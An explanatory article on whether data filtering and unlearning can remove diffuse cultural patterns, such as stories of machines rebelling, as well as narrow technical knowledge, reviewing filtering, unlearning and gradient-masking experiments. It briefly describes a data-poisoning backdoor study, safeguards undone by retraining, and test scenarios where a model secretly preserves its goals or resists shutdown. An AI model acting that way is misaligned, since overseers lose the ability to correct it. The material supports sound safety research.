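# Can data filtering remove diffuse cultural concepts, or only discrete facts?

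## Discrete facts, diffuse concepts and what "removal" means

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a corpus, a body of text collected mostly from the web. Some of that text is unwelcome, such as instructions for dangerous laboratory work, slurs, stereotypes and private data. Developers have several ways to keep this material from shaping the finished model, but researchers have mostly tested them on bounded areas of technical knowledge. It is harder to say whether these methods also work on a pattern spread thinly through the whole corpus. The answer depends on the pattern and on what "removing" it means.

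### How a model learns, and where one can intervene

Training begins with a network of simple computing units. The strengths of the connections between them, the weights, start out as more or less random numbers. Software cuts each document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position the network gives a probability to each possible next token, and the training algorithm compares this with the token that really follows. For a document of $T$ tokens the penalty, or loss, is

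$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. The algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then takes the next batch of text. Over many such steps, and billions or trillions of examples, the network builds up internal features that no programmer specified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of Romantic poetry: after enough of it, a model can recognise a new poem in that style and produce one.

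Each training document slightly changes weights that every other document also changes. This is why Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) warn in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* against thinking of a model as a database with rows to delete. The changes from different documents also add up, so if ten thousand documents shift the weights in the same direction, leaving out a hundred of them makes little difference.

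Developers train language models in stages. The first is pretraining, a long stage that uses a huge and varied corpus. Midtraining follows, on a smaller, more selective mix of data. The term has no standard definition, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training. Post-training then shapes the model into an assistant, using sample conversations and rewards for good answers. A model that hasn't been through post-training is called a base model, and it will continue a text in whatever voice the text suggests.

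Data filtering is the earliest intervention. It removes documents or tokens from the corpus before training, using a list of forbidden words, a small model that scores text, or both in turn. Recall is the share of the target text that a filter catches, and precision is the share of the removed text that was actually target text. Making a filter stricter usually raises recall and lowers precision. Unwanted material may fill only three sentences of an otherwise harmless page, so a filter that can only drop whole documents has to discard a lot of good text to reach the same recall as one that removes tokens. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters tokens to avoid this loss.

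During training, a developer can leave the unwanted text in place and add counter-data, text that outweighs it. Much of this counter-data is now machine-generated. In synthetic document training, the added texts resemble ordinary pretraining documents. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) generated news articles, lecture transcripts, science fiction passages and film plot summaries, among other forms. A developer can also change the loss and leave the text alone. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) keep risky passages in the model's context but train it only to predict the harmless text that follows.

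After training, only the model itself can be changed. Unlearning is further training meant to make the model lose something. It uses a forget set of examples the model should lose and a retain set of examples on which it should stay the same. Concept erasure alters the weights or the activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text) so that nobody can read the concept out of them or get the model to produce it. Steering is a lighter intervention that shifts the activations along a chosen direction while the model generates text, leaving the weights unchanged.

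Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the word "unlearning" for one strict case. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the forget set, and imagine a fresh model trained on everything in $D$ except $F$. A method has unlearned $F$ if its result is indistinguishable from that fresh model, up to a tolerance $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_{D\setminus F})\big) \le \tau$$

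Here $\Theta'$ is the model after unlearning, and $\Theta_{D\setminus F}$ is the model trained from scratch on $D\setminus F$. $\mathcal{L}$ is the distribution of outcomes, since training is random, and $\mathrm{Dist}$ is an agreed measure of distance. The definition assumes that someone can write down $F$, but requests such as "forget harmful behaviour" come with no such list. Yoon et al. treat these requests as a different problem, that of choosing and enforcing a policy.

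### Four properties that place a pattern on a scale

A developer might want to remove a laboratory protocol from a model, or the story of the created being that turns on its makers. The protocol is a step-by-step procedure that appears in the methods sections of a few hundred research papers. Mary Shelley told the story in *Frankenstein* in 1818. A century later, Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot" and depicted a robot revolt. The story appears again in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, with the murderous computer HAL 9000, and it also turns up in film reviews, office jokes about the printer and news items about chatbots.

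The protocol is a discrete fact, a precise piece of knowledge stated in a small, identifiable set of documents. The story is a diffuse concept, a pattern that appears in very many documents, often without being named, and that overlaps with other patterns. Media researchers have terms for similar patterns. *New Election, Same Old Story* (2026), a paper on election rumours, borrows "trope" from film studies for a recurring plot point, theme or character type. *Mapping News Narratives Using LLMs and Narrative-Structured Text Embeddings* (2024) defines a "cultural narrative" as the meaning that many separate stories in a community share.

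"Discrete" and "diffuse" name the ends of a scale. Bogen and colleagues sort the targets of unlearning along a similar range, from observed information, such as a phone number printed in a training document, through what a model can derive from several documents together, to "higher-order concepts" such as toxicity or Cubism. They decline to draw boundaries between these classes. That seems right, and four measurable properties are more useful here than a boundary would be.

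The share of documents that carry the pattern is easy to count if the pattern has a name. *LMEnt* (2025) provides a research corpus of 10.5 million chunks of text with about 400 million tagged mentions of people, places and other entities, so researchers can look up how often each one occurs. Full-scale corpora hold at least hundreds of millions of documents (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Ignorance*), so a protocol found in three hundred papers would appear in about one document in a million, or fewer. Nobody can look up the story this way. Whoever counts it first has to decide whether to include a joke about a spiteful printer or a report on a crashed self-driving car, and the total may change a lot depending on that decision.

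Redundancy, a separate matter, is how many independent ways the corpus supplies a pattern, and so how much a developer could delete before a model failed to learn it. The papers with the protocol largely repeat one another, and few texts outside them spell out the steps. The story has no such core. If a developer deleted every novel about robots, reviews would still retell the plots. In 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari said on a talk show that OpenAI's GPT-4 had lied to a human worker to get past a puzzle meant to keep robots out of websites, and he repeated the anecdote on a comedy show and in a newspaper op-ed. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) disputes the anecdote, but has to retell it to do so. Even for a single song or book, as Jha, Allouah and Khatua (2026) point out in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, a person who wants it suppressed cannot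 know which quotations and near-duplicates in a trillion-token corpus support the model's ability to reproduce it. One way to measure redundancy is to estimate influence, ranking training documents by how much each contributed to a given answer, as in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). The pattern is closer to the discrete end if a few documents account for most of the total influence, and closer to the diffuse end if the influence is spread over many.

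A filter can find a pattern more easily when the pattern has tell-tale words. A protocol contains the names of specific enzymes and reagents, along with temperatures, whereas the rebellion story needs no particular word. A search for "robot" could miss *Frankenstein*, whose creature is not a machine, and would return the friendly R2-D2 as well as robots that kill. The guidelines for human judges in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) say to ignore style, setting, names and length when comparing two narratives, but a word search relies heavily on those features. Topic models have the same limitation because they sort text by vocabulary. *From Topic to Transition Structure* (2026) describes a military passage and a romantic one that both serve as the moment of departure in their novels; a topic model would put them in different categories. Hate speech can also lack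 tell-tale words. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) cites a racist sentence that ties a person's worth to the melanin in their skin without using a slur or naming a group. One can measure how well words identify a pattern by computing the recall and precision of the best word list anyone can devise against human labels.

The more a target overlaps with material worth keeping, the more useful material is lost by removing it. The protocol shares sterile technique, equipment and much basic biology with harmless work, so a developer has to decide whether to remove that background knowledge along with the steps. The story overlaps with far more: writing about rebellious children, slave revolts, industrial accidents and computer security, and the whole literature on AI safety, which describes how machines might misbehave so that people can prevent it. When the overlap is in the model's internal representations,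 researchers call it entanglement. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) treats entanglement as a matter of degree, and *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), on image generators, expresses it as a coefficient between 0 and 1.

The four properties do not always vary together. "Paris is the capital of France" is a precise fact, but many documents state or assume it, so it behaves like a diffuse concept in the first two respects and like a discrete one in the third. Crude slurs are common but easy to search for. Harari's anecdote is a mixed case, because a filter could catch its proper names but not its moral. For any removal method, it therefore helps to identify which property makes removal difficult, since a better classifier can help with missing keywords but not with overlap.

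### Four meanings of "removed"

If a developer applies one of these methods and says the pattern is gone, the claim could mean any of four things, each of which needs a different kind of test.

| "Removed" means that the model… | Test on the protocol | Test on the story |
|---|---|---|
| cannot recognise the pattern | Ask which of two methods sections follows the protocol | Ask which of two plots has a creation turning on its maker |
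| cannot describe it | Ask for the step that comes after a given one | Ask what usually becomes of the inventor in such tales |
| does not act it out by default | Ask a general question in the field and see whether the steps appear unasked | Cast the model as an AI system facing shutdown and see what it chooses |
| does not regain it quickly when retrained | Train on some of the papers, then repeat the questions | Train on some of the stories, then repeat the scenarios |

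Recognition is testable by plain questions, but also without the model answering anything. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes the activations as its input. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, build probes for abstract concepts such as ambition and envy. They generate pairs of sentences with the same structure, of which only one shows the concept. A character who aims for a million followers this year is ambitious, for instance, though the word never occurs. For each sentence they take a vector of activations $h$ from one layer of the network and fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

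$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

comes out above 0.5 when the concept is present and below 0.5 when it is absent; $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. As a control they scramble the training labels. If the probe still did well, its score would reflect something other than the concept. A failed linear probe is weaker evidence than it looks, because the information may be there in a form that no straight-line rule can pick up, and *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) accordingly uses nonlinear probes as well.

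The familiar tests of description use multiple-choice questions, fill-in-the-blank questions and open questions. A low score on these tests doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge, because a model that refuses every question on a subject scores as low as one that never learned it. Yoon and colleagues criticize common benchmarks for rewarding refusal. Repeating the questions in other words or another language partly addresses the problem. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) explains the difficulty by dividing the network into a backbone, which forms the internal representation, and a decoder, which turns that representation into words. Changing only the decoder can stop the model from answering while leaving the representation unchanged.

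The third meaning concerns propensity, which is what a model tends to do rather than what it knows or can do. Tice and colleagues test it with short scenarios. In one, the model designs its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own goals. The score is the rate at which the model picks the bad option, averaged over several wordings and both orders of the answers, because models can favour an option for its position. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, add an option that is wrong for an unrelated reason, which helps distinguish a tendency from incompetence. Choosing an answer in a quiz is still quite different from acting in a long task. This meaning barely applies to the protocol, because a procedure is something to know and hardly a way to behave. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering itself works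 differently on knowledge and on propensities.

A relearning test checks for knowledge that remains in a model after unlearning, by retraining the model on a fixed, modest amount of text and measuring how much comes back. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) defines recovery as accuracy on the forgotten material after retraining minus accuracy just after unlearning. What recovery shows depends on the retraining text, which in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) may come from the forget set, the retain set or neither. If the model recovers the protocol after training on unrelated text, the protocol must still have been in the weights, because that text could not have taught it. Low recovery is also ambiguous, since a model badly damaged by unlearning will not relearn much of anything. The proper comparison is with a model that never saw the material. One can train such a model for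 the protocol, but for the story one would need a large corpus that doesn't contain it, and it is unclear whether anyone could assemble one. Without that baseline, quick recovery may mean either that the model retained the story or that it reconstructed it from material about revolts and broken machines.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks removal in three levels: the model stops producing the material, its internal representation of the material weakens, and the knowledge is gone. This ranking suits the protocol, where a developer would want the strongest removal possible. It doesn't suit the story of rebellious machines. There, a developer wants to remove the model's tendency to act like the machines, preferably in a way that lasts through retraining, and would usually regard losing knowledge of the story as damage. A model that couldn't recognise the story would be no use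 for reviewing *Frankenstein* or for noticing that a user has asked it to play HAL. It might also still resist shutdown in a scenario, for reasons it learned from something other than fiction.

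## Filtering out narrow technical knowledge

Filtering has worked best on relatively discrete targets, such as weapons-related biology and clinical medicine. Several groups have trained models from scratch without this material and compared them with otherwise identical models trained on the unfiltered data. Attempts to filter out broader concepts should be judged against these results.

### The Deep Ignorance pipeline

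O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model that anyone could download and modify but that wouldn't help users build a biological weapon. Safeguards added after training work poorly for such a model, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards with further training. As a stand-in for real weapons recipes, the team used published science that a weapon-maker would need but that is harmless in itself, on subjects such as dual-use virology and the genetic engineering of viruses. The existing WMDP benchmark supplied 24,453 such papers and 66,360 papers on general biology, so the team had a large set of labelled examples before it built any filter.

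The first stage used a list of forbidden terms. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, searched 15,231 of the target papers for technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text, then checked that each one was relevant to biological risk. The researchers dropped any term that was too common in general biology, which left 6,178, including "phlebovirus" and "viral assembly". A program then scanned the whole corpus of about 410 million documents for these terms. Any document with fewer than two of them stayed in without further checks, which was the case for 91.58% of the pretraining documents.

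Documents with two or more terms could go on to a second stage, a small classifier called ModernBERT-Large. The team had trained it on 198,184 labelled documents. Some of these were target papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and news articles, so that the classifier would also recognise the knowledge outside scientific journals. A document was removed if the classifier scored any part of it above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a very low threshold. Even with both stages running on the whole corpus, filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

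The main experiments compared two versions of the filter. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the term list had flagged, or 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. The "weak" filter did the same in pretraining, but in midtraining it kept flagged documents that the classifier judged harmless and removed only 4.96%. The team trained each model, which had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights), from scratch on 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and 50 billion of midtraining text. The filtered models trained on some documents twice so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

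A model can beat chance on the WMDP biology questions without knowing any biology. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. The researchers therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. They also built a second test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. To measure general ability, they used MMLU (exam questions on 57 subjects), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation).

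| Score in % | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target biology, multiple choice | 42.97 | 35.37 | 33.99 |
| Target biology, answers rated separately | 36.34 | 24.44 | 26.77 |
| MMLU | 44.92 | 43.21 | 44.82 |
| PIQA | 76.44 | 75.73 | 76.88 |
| LAMBADA | 47.08 | 47.29 | 54.05 |
| HellaSwag | 55.75 | 55.90 | 55.78 |

The filtered models scored about ten points above chance on the first biology test, so some knowledge or test-taking skill had survived. They scored at chance on the second. The strong filter removed almost twice as much midtraining text as the weak one but didn't lower multiple-choice scores any further. General scores hardly changed, except for a rise on LAMBADA with the weak filter, probably because the mix of documents had changed.

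Next the team tried to put the knowledge back by retraining the models on the target papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. For comparison they used circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when it processes dangerous text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with existing post-training safeguards. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the target material. Circuit breaking had therefore only hidden the knowledge, while filtering had kept the models from learning most of it.

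O'Brien and colleagues don't regard 10,000 steps of retraining as a high barrier in itself, since someone who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands. They expect good retraining data to be scarcer, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

A filtered model can still use the knowledge if somebody supplies it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of target papers and tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. They could apply facts they hadn't learned in training, so a filtered model with a search tool could look up what it lacked. Circuit breaking did prevent this, and it worked well alongside filtering, but no combination held up when the models were retrained and then given the abstract with the questions. This weakness would be greater for a behavioural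 pattern, because a prompt can describe a rebellious machine in one sentence.

As well as filtering, the team tried teaching the model falsehoods. They had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rewrite the target papers with wrong information, and added the results to the midtraining data. This brought no clear benefit over filtering alone, and on several tests it raised the scores it was meant to lower. The researchers suspect that the false papers still taught the model the field's vocabulary, which helped it guess.

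### Weapons-related text at Anthropic

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran a similar experiment on a wider target, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared several kinds of classifier. They had no labelled documents, so they asked a language model to write harmful and harmless ones, and scored most of the classifiers on these by F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

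$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules about what to flag, reached an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples reached 0.94. Running Sonnet over a whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team tried using it to recheck only the documents that the smaller model had flagged. With this second check, filtering stopped working, and the resulting model did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. This is probably because real web documents differ from the synthetic ones used to test the classifier. A high F1 on synthetic documents is therefore weak evidence that a filter will work on a real corpus, even for a subject as well defined as weapons knowledge.

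The small classifier alone did work. Accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues report this as a 33% reduction, because they count only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would give:

$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25} \approx 0.33$$

They found no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or harmless chemistry and biology at the threshold they chose. Stricter thresholds reduced performance most in chemistry and biology. The result agrees with Deep Ignorance but is weaker evidence, because the unfiltered model had little knowledge of the subject, two-thirds of it remained after filtering, and nobody tried to restore the rest by retraining.

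### Removing tokens instead of documents

Both teams removed whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried to filter more finely, removing medicine while keeping biology, the field closest to it. They had reason to think documents were too coarse a unit, because GPT-2, an early language model that Radford helped build, had learned some French from a corpus of English pages, a few of which quoted French phrases.

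To label single tokens, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which a person can interpret. They found 600 features with medical meanings. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" rather than just the last word. The researchers used these labels to train a classifier that needs less compute. It uses the text on both sides of a token, since only context shows whether "virus" is a medical or a computing term. One version of the filter left the medical tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them. The other, which worked better, also replaced them with a blank marker.

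Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters at many filter settings, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For any given level of damage to medicine, token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering. They then measured how the effect changes with size, in models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Suppose a filtered model trained with an amount of computation $C$ reaches a loss $\ell$ on medical text, and let $L_0(c)$ be the loss that an unfiltered model reaches with computation $c$. Then

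$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{L_0^{-1}(\ell)}$$

A slowdown of 100 means that an unfiltered model would have matched the filtered model's performance in medicine with a hundredth of the training. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

Other tests support this. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their biology scores fell slightly, while their scores in other sciences and the humanities held steady. The token-filtered model's answers to everyday health questions were at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, and it told one user that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. It also resisted retraining better than a model treated with RMU, a standard unlearning method that pushes the internal representation of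 unwanted text towards a random direction. The RMU model needed 13 times fewer tokens than the token-filtered model to catch up with the unfiltered one.

The results depend heavily on label accuracy. When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective, though further errors mattered less. A poor classifier can still be useful if its threshold is low enough to catch nearly all the text it is meant to remove. Large models then learn what they need from the remaining harmless text, though they perform somewhat worse overall. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents filtered tokens only slightly less well than those trained on finer labels.

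Rathi and Radford also taught their models to refuse medical questions, expecting that a lack of medical knowledge might make this harder to learn. The model trained with medical tokens blanked out refused these questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. They attribute this to the model only having to separate words it had learned from words it had not. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one at finer distinctions within medicine, such as telling neurology from infectious disease.

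At the end of their paper, Rathi and Radford discuss other kinds of targets, including the "fuzzy" traits that make up a model's character, stories about misaligned AI that might become self-fulfilling, and texts from which a model could learn to scheme. They write that their results "likely extend to these domains", but they tested none of them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering does not work as well on propensities such as toxicity. Rathi and Radford's explanation of the refusal results also relies on medicine having its own vocabulary, which a story about betrayal lacks, so the results may not carry over.

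### Confining knowledge to a part of the network

If labels will always be incomplete, a developer might keep the unwanted text in the corpus and control which part of the network it affects. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did this with selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. When the model trains on text labelled as unwanted, only the reserved weights change. When it trains on text labelled as safe, the reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled text updates all the weights. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

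The method tolerates missed labels because unlabelled text on the subject tends to update the weights that already specialise in it. Shilov and colleagues measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled total.

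In a more realistic test, they removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general ability, their model had less biology knowledge than one trained without the biology articles. It also had less than one trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science. However, it learned general knowledge about 5 or 6% less efficiently. The team then retrained the models on an equal mix of biology and other articles until each matched an unfiltered model on biology. This took 92 million biology tokens with their method and 85 million after ordinary filtering, but only 13 million after RMU.

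*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), from AE Studio with Anthropic, extended the idea to several subjects at once. The researchers added a small module to every layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. A developer can delete any of the modules or leave them on for a vetted laboratory, so one training run replaces a separate filtered model for each group of users. At 800 million parameters, the modular model nearly matched five separately filtered models with a fifth of the training compute, and the pattern held from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

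The team also removed the labels from half of the training data. They scored each model by the fraction of its training the unfiltered model needed to reach the same loss, so a score of 1 means nothing was removed. Ordinary filtering let the unlabelled half through and scored 0.85 on the subjects it should have removed, while the modular model scored 0.60. This is the most promising result here for removing something hard to label, but the team removed the labels at random. A filter for a story or an attitude would mostly miss the texts that never name it, and those texts might not resemble the labelled ones closely enough to end up in the same module. Roland and colleagues list non-random labelling errors as an open question.

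They also caution that although the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as both grow, a large filtered model still has more knowledge of the forbidden subject than a small filtered one. This caution applies to every claim about scale in this area. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model.

### Training against the subject as well

Even a careful filter leaves traces of its target in the corpus. The newest proposal uses some of the removed text as a counterweight. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, took medicine as their target again and removed the most medical documents, up to 20% of all tokens. They then trained on the rest and, after every 50 ordinary steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting a batch of the removed documents. In simplified form, that step is

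$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_F(\theta)$$

where $L_F$ is the loss on the medical text, $\eta$ is the usual step size and $c$ sets the strength. An ordinary training step has a minus sign instead of the plus.

The damage extended beyond the documents used to cause it, to medical exam questions and research papers, and some of it reached biology. In the largest model, with about a billion parameters, the added steps raised the loss on biology questions by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone, and the loss on medical questions by 4.09, compared with 1.27. Each model was then retrained on articles from PubMed, a medical research database, until it predicted such articles as well as the unfiltered model did. This took 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million with the added steps, about twenty times as many. Even the larger amount is only a hundredth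 of one percent of the tokens used to pretrain the model.

The tests measured different things, which may explain why these numbers seem to clash with the earlier ones, where the effect of filtering lasted through 85 million tokens of further training on Wikipedia and 305 million in Deep Ignorance. Glarou and Jaggi's models had trained on educational web pages, so a little PubMed text probably taught them the style of a journal article, which lowers the loss before they have learned much medicine. In the Wikipedia experiment, the style was already familiar and only the content was new. O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers, which depend even less on style. A claim that filtered knowledge is hard to restore is therefore difficult to interpret without knowing how the researchers measured its return.

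### Why filtering worked on these targets

Of the four properties from the previous section, the share of documents that contain the target matters least. Weapons-related biology is rare. One filter that O'Brien and colleagues built removed a document only if a classifier scored it above 0.5, and it removed just 0.94% of the pretraining documents. Medicine is far more common, yet filtering worked there too. Filtering out a common target means removing more text, but that alone doesn't make a filter fail.

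Redundancy did little to weaken filtering either, because the filters could find the repeated material. Thousands of pages explain what an antibiotic does, but nearly all of them look medical, so a classifier that recognises one will usually recognise the next. The experiments with flipped labels show that the benefit of filtering fades quickly when the filter misses copies.

Much of the success therefore depends on vocabulary. The 6,178-term list in Deep Ignorance caught 98% of the target documents in a test set that included ordinary web pages. Expert-labelled papers made it possible to build and check the list. Anthropic's team had no such papers, and its best-scoring classifier failed on real documents.

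Filtering mostly damaged knowledge that overlapped with its target. On the same test set, the Deep Ignorance list had a precision of only 44%, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless. General ability survived because the web holds plenty of other text that teaches grammar, common sense and history. Less such text was available for neighbouring subjects, and most of the measurable losses in these experiments were in biology and chemistry. Anthropic warns that some dangerous abilities may be so bound up with general knowledge that neither filtering nor separate modules can isolate them cleanly.

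All of these targets were also forms of knowledge, so the researchers could test a model by asking questions with right answers or by measuring how well it predicted specialist text. A low score counted as success. None of the main tests measured how a filtered model behaved in a given situation.

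## Labelling a broad pattern and the cost of labelling errors

O'Brien and colleagues could build their biology filter from thousands of expert-labelled papers. Nobody has such a collection for a stereotype or for the story of the rebellious machine. A developer who wants to filter out one of these has to define what counts as an instance, then get people or a language model to label sample documents by that definition. The classifier learns from those labels, including any labelling errors. If two careful readers would label the same page differently, a more powerful classifier won't help, because there is no agreed answer for it to learn.

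### Why readers disagree about a broad pattern

Toxicity is a useful test case because researchers have a working definition of it. Perspective API, a widely used classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit trained on online comments, counts language as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) had 49 annotators judge machine-written text by similar rules, with at least three people rating each sample. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The annotators answered "not sure" only about 1% of the time, so they disagreed even though they felt fairly certain.

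Some of the difficulty in labelling comes from the language itself. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) point out in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that a slur is less offensive when a member of the group it insults uses it. Raters also disagree about sarcasm and political anger.

When the target is a narrative, annotators must also consider how each writer uses it. A novelist may depict a machine that murders its crew, a critic may call the plot lazy, a safety researcher may describe the same behaviour in order to prevent it, and a comedian may parody it. All four texts contain the story, but whether a developer should remove them all depends on how each one affects a model in training, which annotators can't determine by reading more closely. The critic's review might help by mocking the idea that machines rebel, or do harm by retelling the plot. Annotators need a rule for such cases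 before anyone has run the experiment that would justify it. A word list that removes nearly all writing about AI avoids the need for this rule, but it also removes the review and the safety research.

The rule also needs a threshold for how much of a page the story must fill, because a plot, unlike a medical term, has no particular tokens to remove.

### What a 95% filter leaves behind

Suppose a corpus has $N$ documents and a fraction $\pi$ of them carry the pattern. A filter has recall $R$, and it wrongly removes a fraction $f$ of the harmless documents, which is its false-positive rate. Then

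$$\text{missed} = N\pi(1-R), \qquad \text{wrongly removed} = N(1-\pi)f$$

In a hypothetical example, a filter with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate screens 100 million documents, once for a rare topic and once for a common narrative.

| | Topic in 0.1% of documents | Narrative in 10% of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with the pattern | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Missed by the filter | 5,000 | 500,000 |
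| Harmless documents removed | 999,000 | 900,000 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 91.3% |
| Pattern's share of what remains | 0.005% | 0.56% |

Precision is misleading here. It is very low for the topic, where more than nine in ten of the documents the filter removes are harmless, yet the filter removes only 1% of the corpus and leaves very little of the topic behind. Precision is very high for the narrative, but the filter leaves half a million documents that contain it, five times as many as the topic had before filtering. Reducing the narrative to 5,000 documents would require a recall of 99.95%.

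Nobody could confirm such a figure, because that would mean finding five missed documents in every ten thousand, and human labels for broad patterns are much noisier than that. Using the same error rates in both columns also makes the narrative look easier to filter than it is. At 80% recall, two million documents would remain.

### Does the count or the share of the remaining documents matter?

If a fixed number of examples is enough to teach a model a pattern, the 500,000 documents left after filtering are probably far more than enough. If the model instead learns in proportion to the pattern's share of the corpus, cutting that share from 10% to 0.56% could greatly reduce what it learns. There is evidence for both possibilities, from different kinds of filtering target.

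The best evidence that the number of documents matters more than their share of the corpus comes from data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted texts in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish, then trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when 250 documents were planted, but not when 100 were. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest, so the share varied about twentyfold while the number needed hardly changed.

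Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that a fact's share of the training text can matter more than how often it appears. They mixed 320,000 invented biographies into web text and trained a model with 70 million parameters. The model memorised almost nothing when biographies made up a quarter or less of the text, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. Longer training made little difference. At a 20% share, the model recalled hardly any biographies even after training on each one about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues argue that a model with limited capacity does best to store whatever lowers its overall loss the most, and the biographies lower it too little when their share is small. The threshold falls as models grow, so a large model could learn the same biographies from a much smaller share.

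Gibberish after a trigger and a stranger's birthplace are both very unlike a cultural pattern. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tested something closer to one, using about 8,000 documents that expressed a belief about bears. The researchers deleted the sentences that stated the belief from a growing proportion of the documents. The trained model changed little until fewer than a quarter of the documents still stated it. A filter with a recall of 75% would therefore have achieved very little. The number and share of documents stating the belief fell together, so the test can't separate their effects.

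A model's political opinions seem to follow the balance of opinion in its training data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.91 between the stances in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and those of the base model. This is only a correlation, since nobody changed the balance of the corpus to test whether the model's stances would change too.

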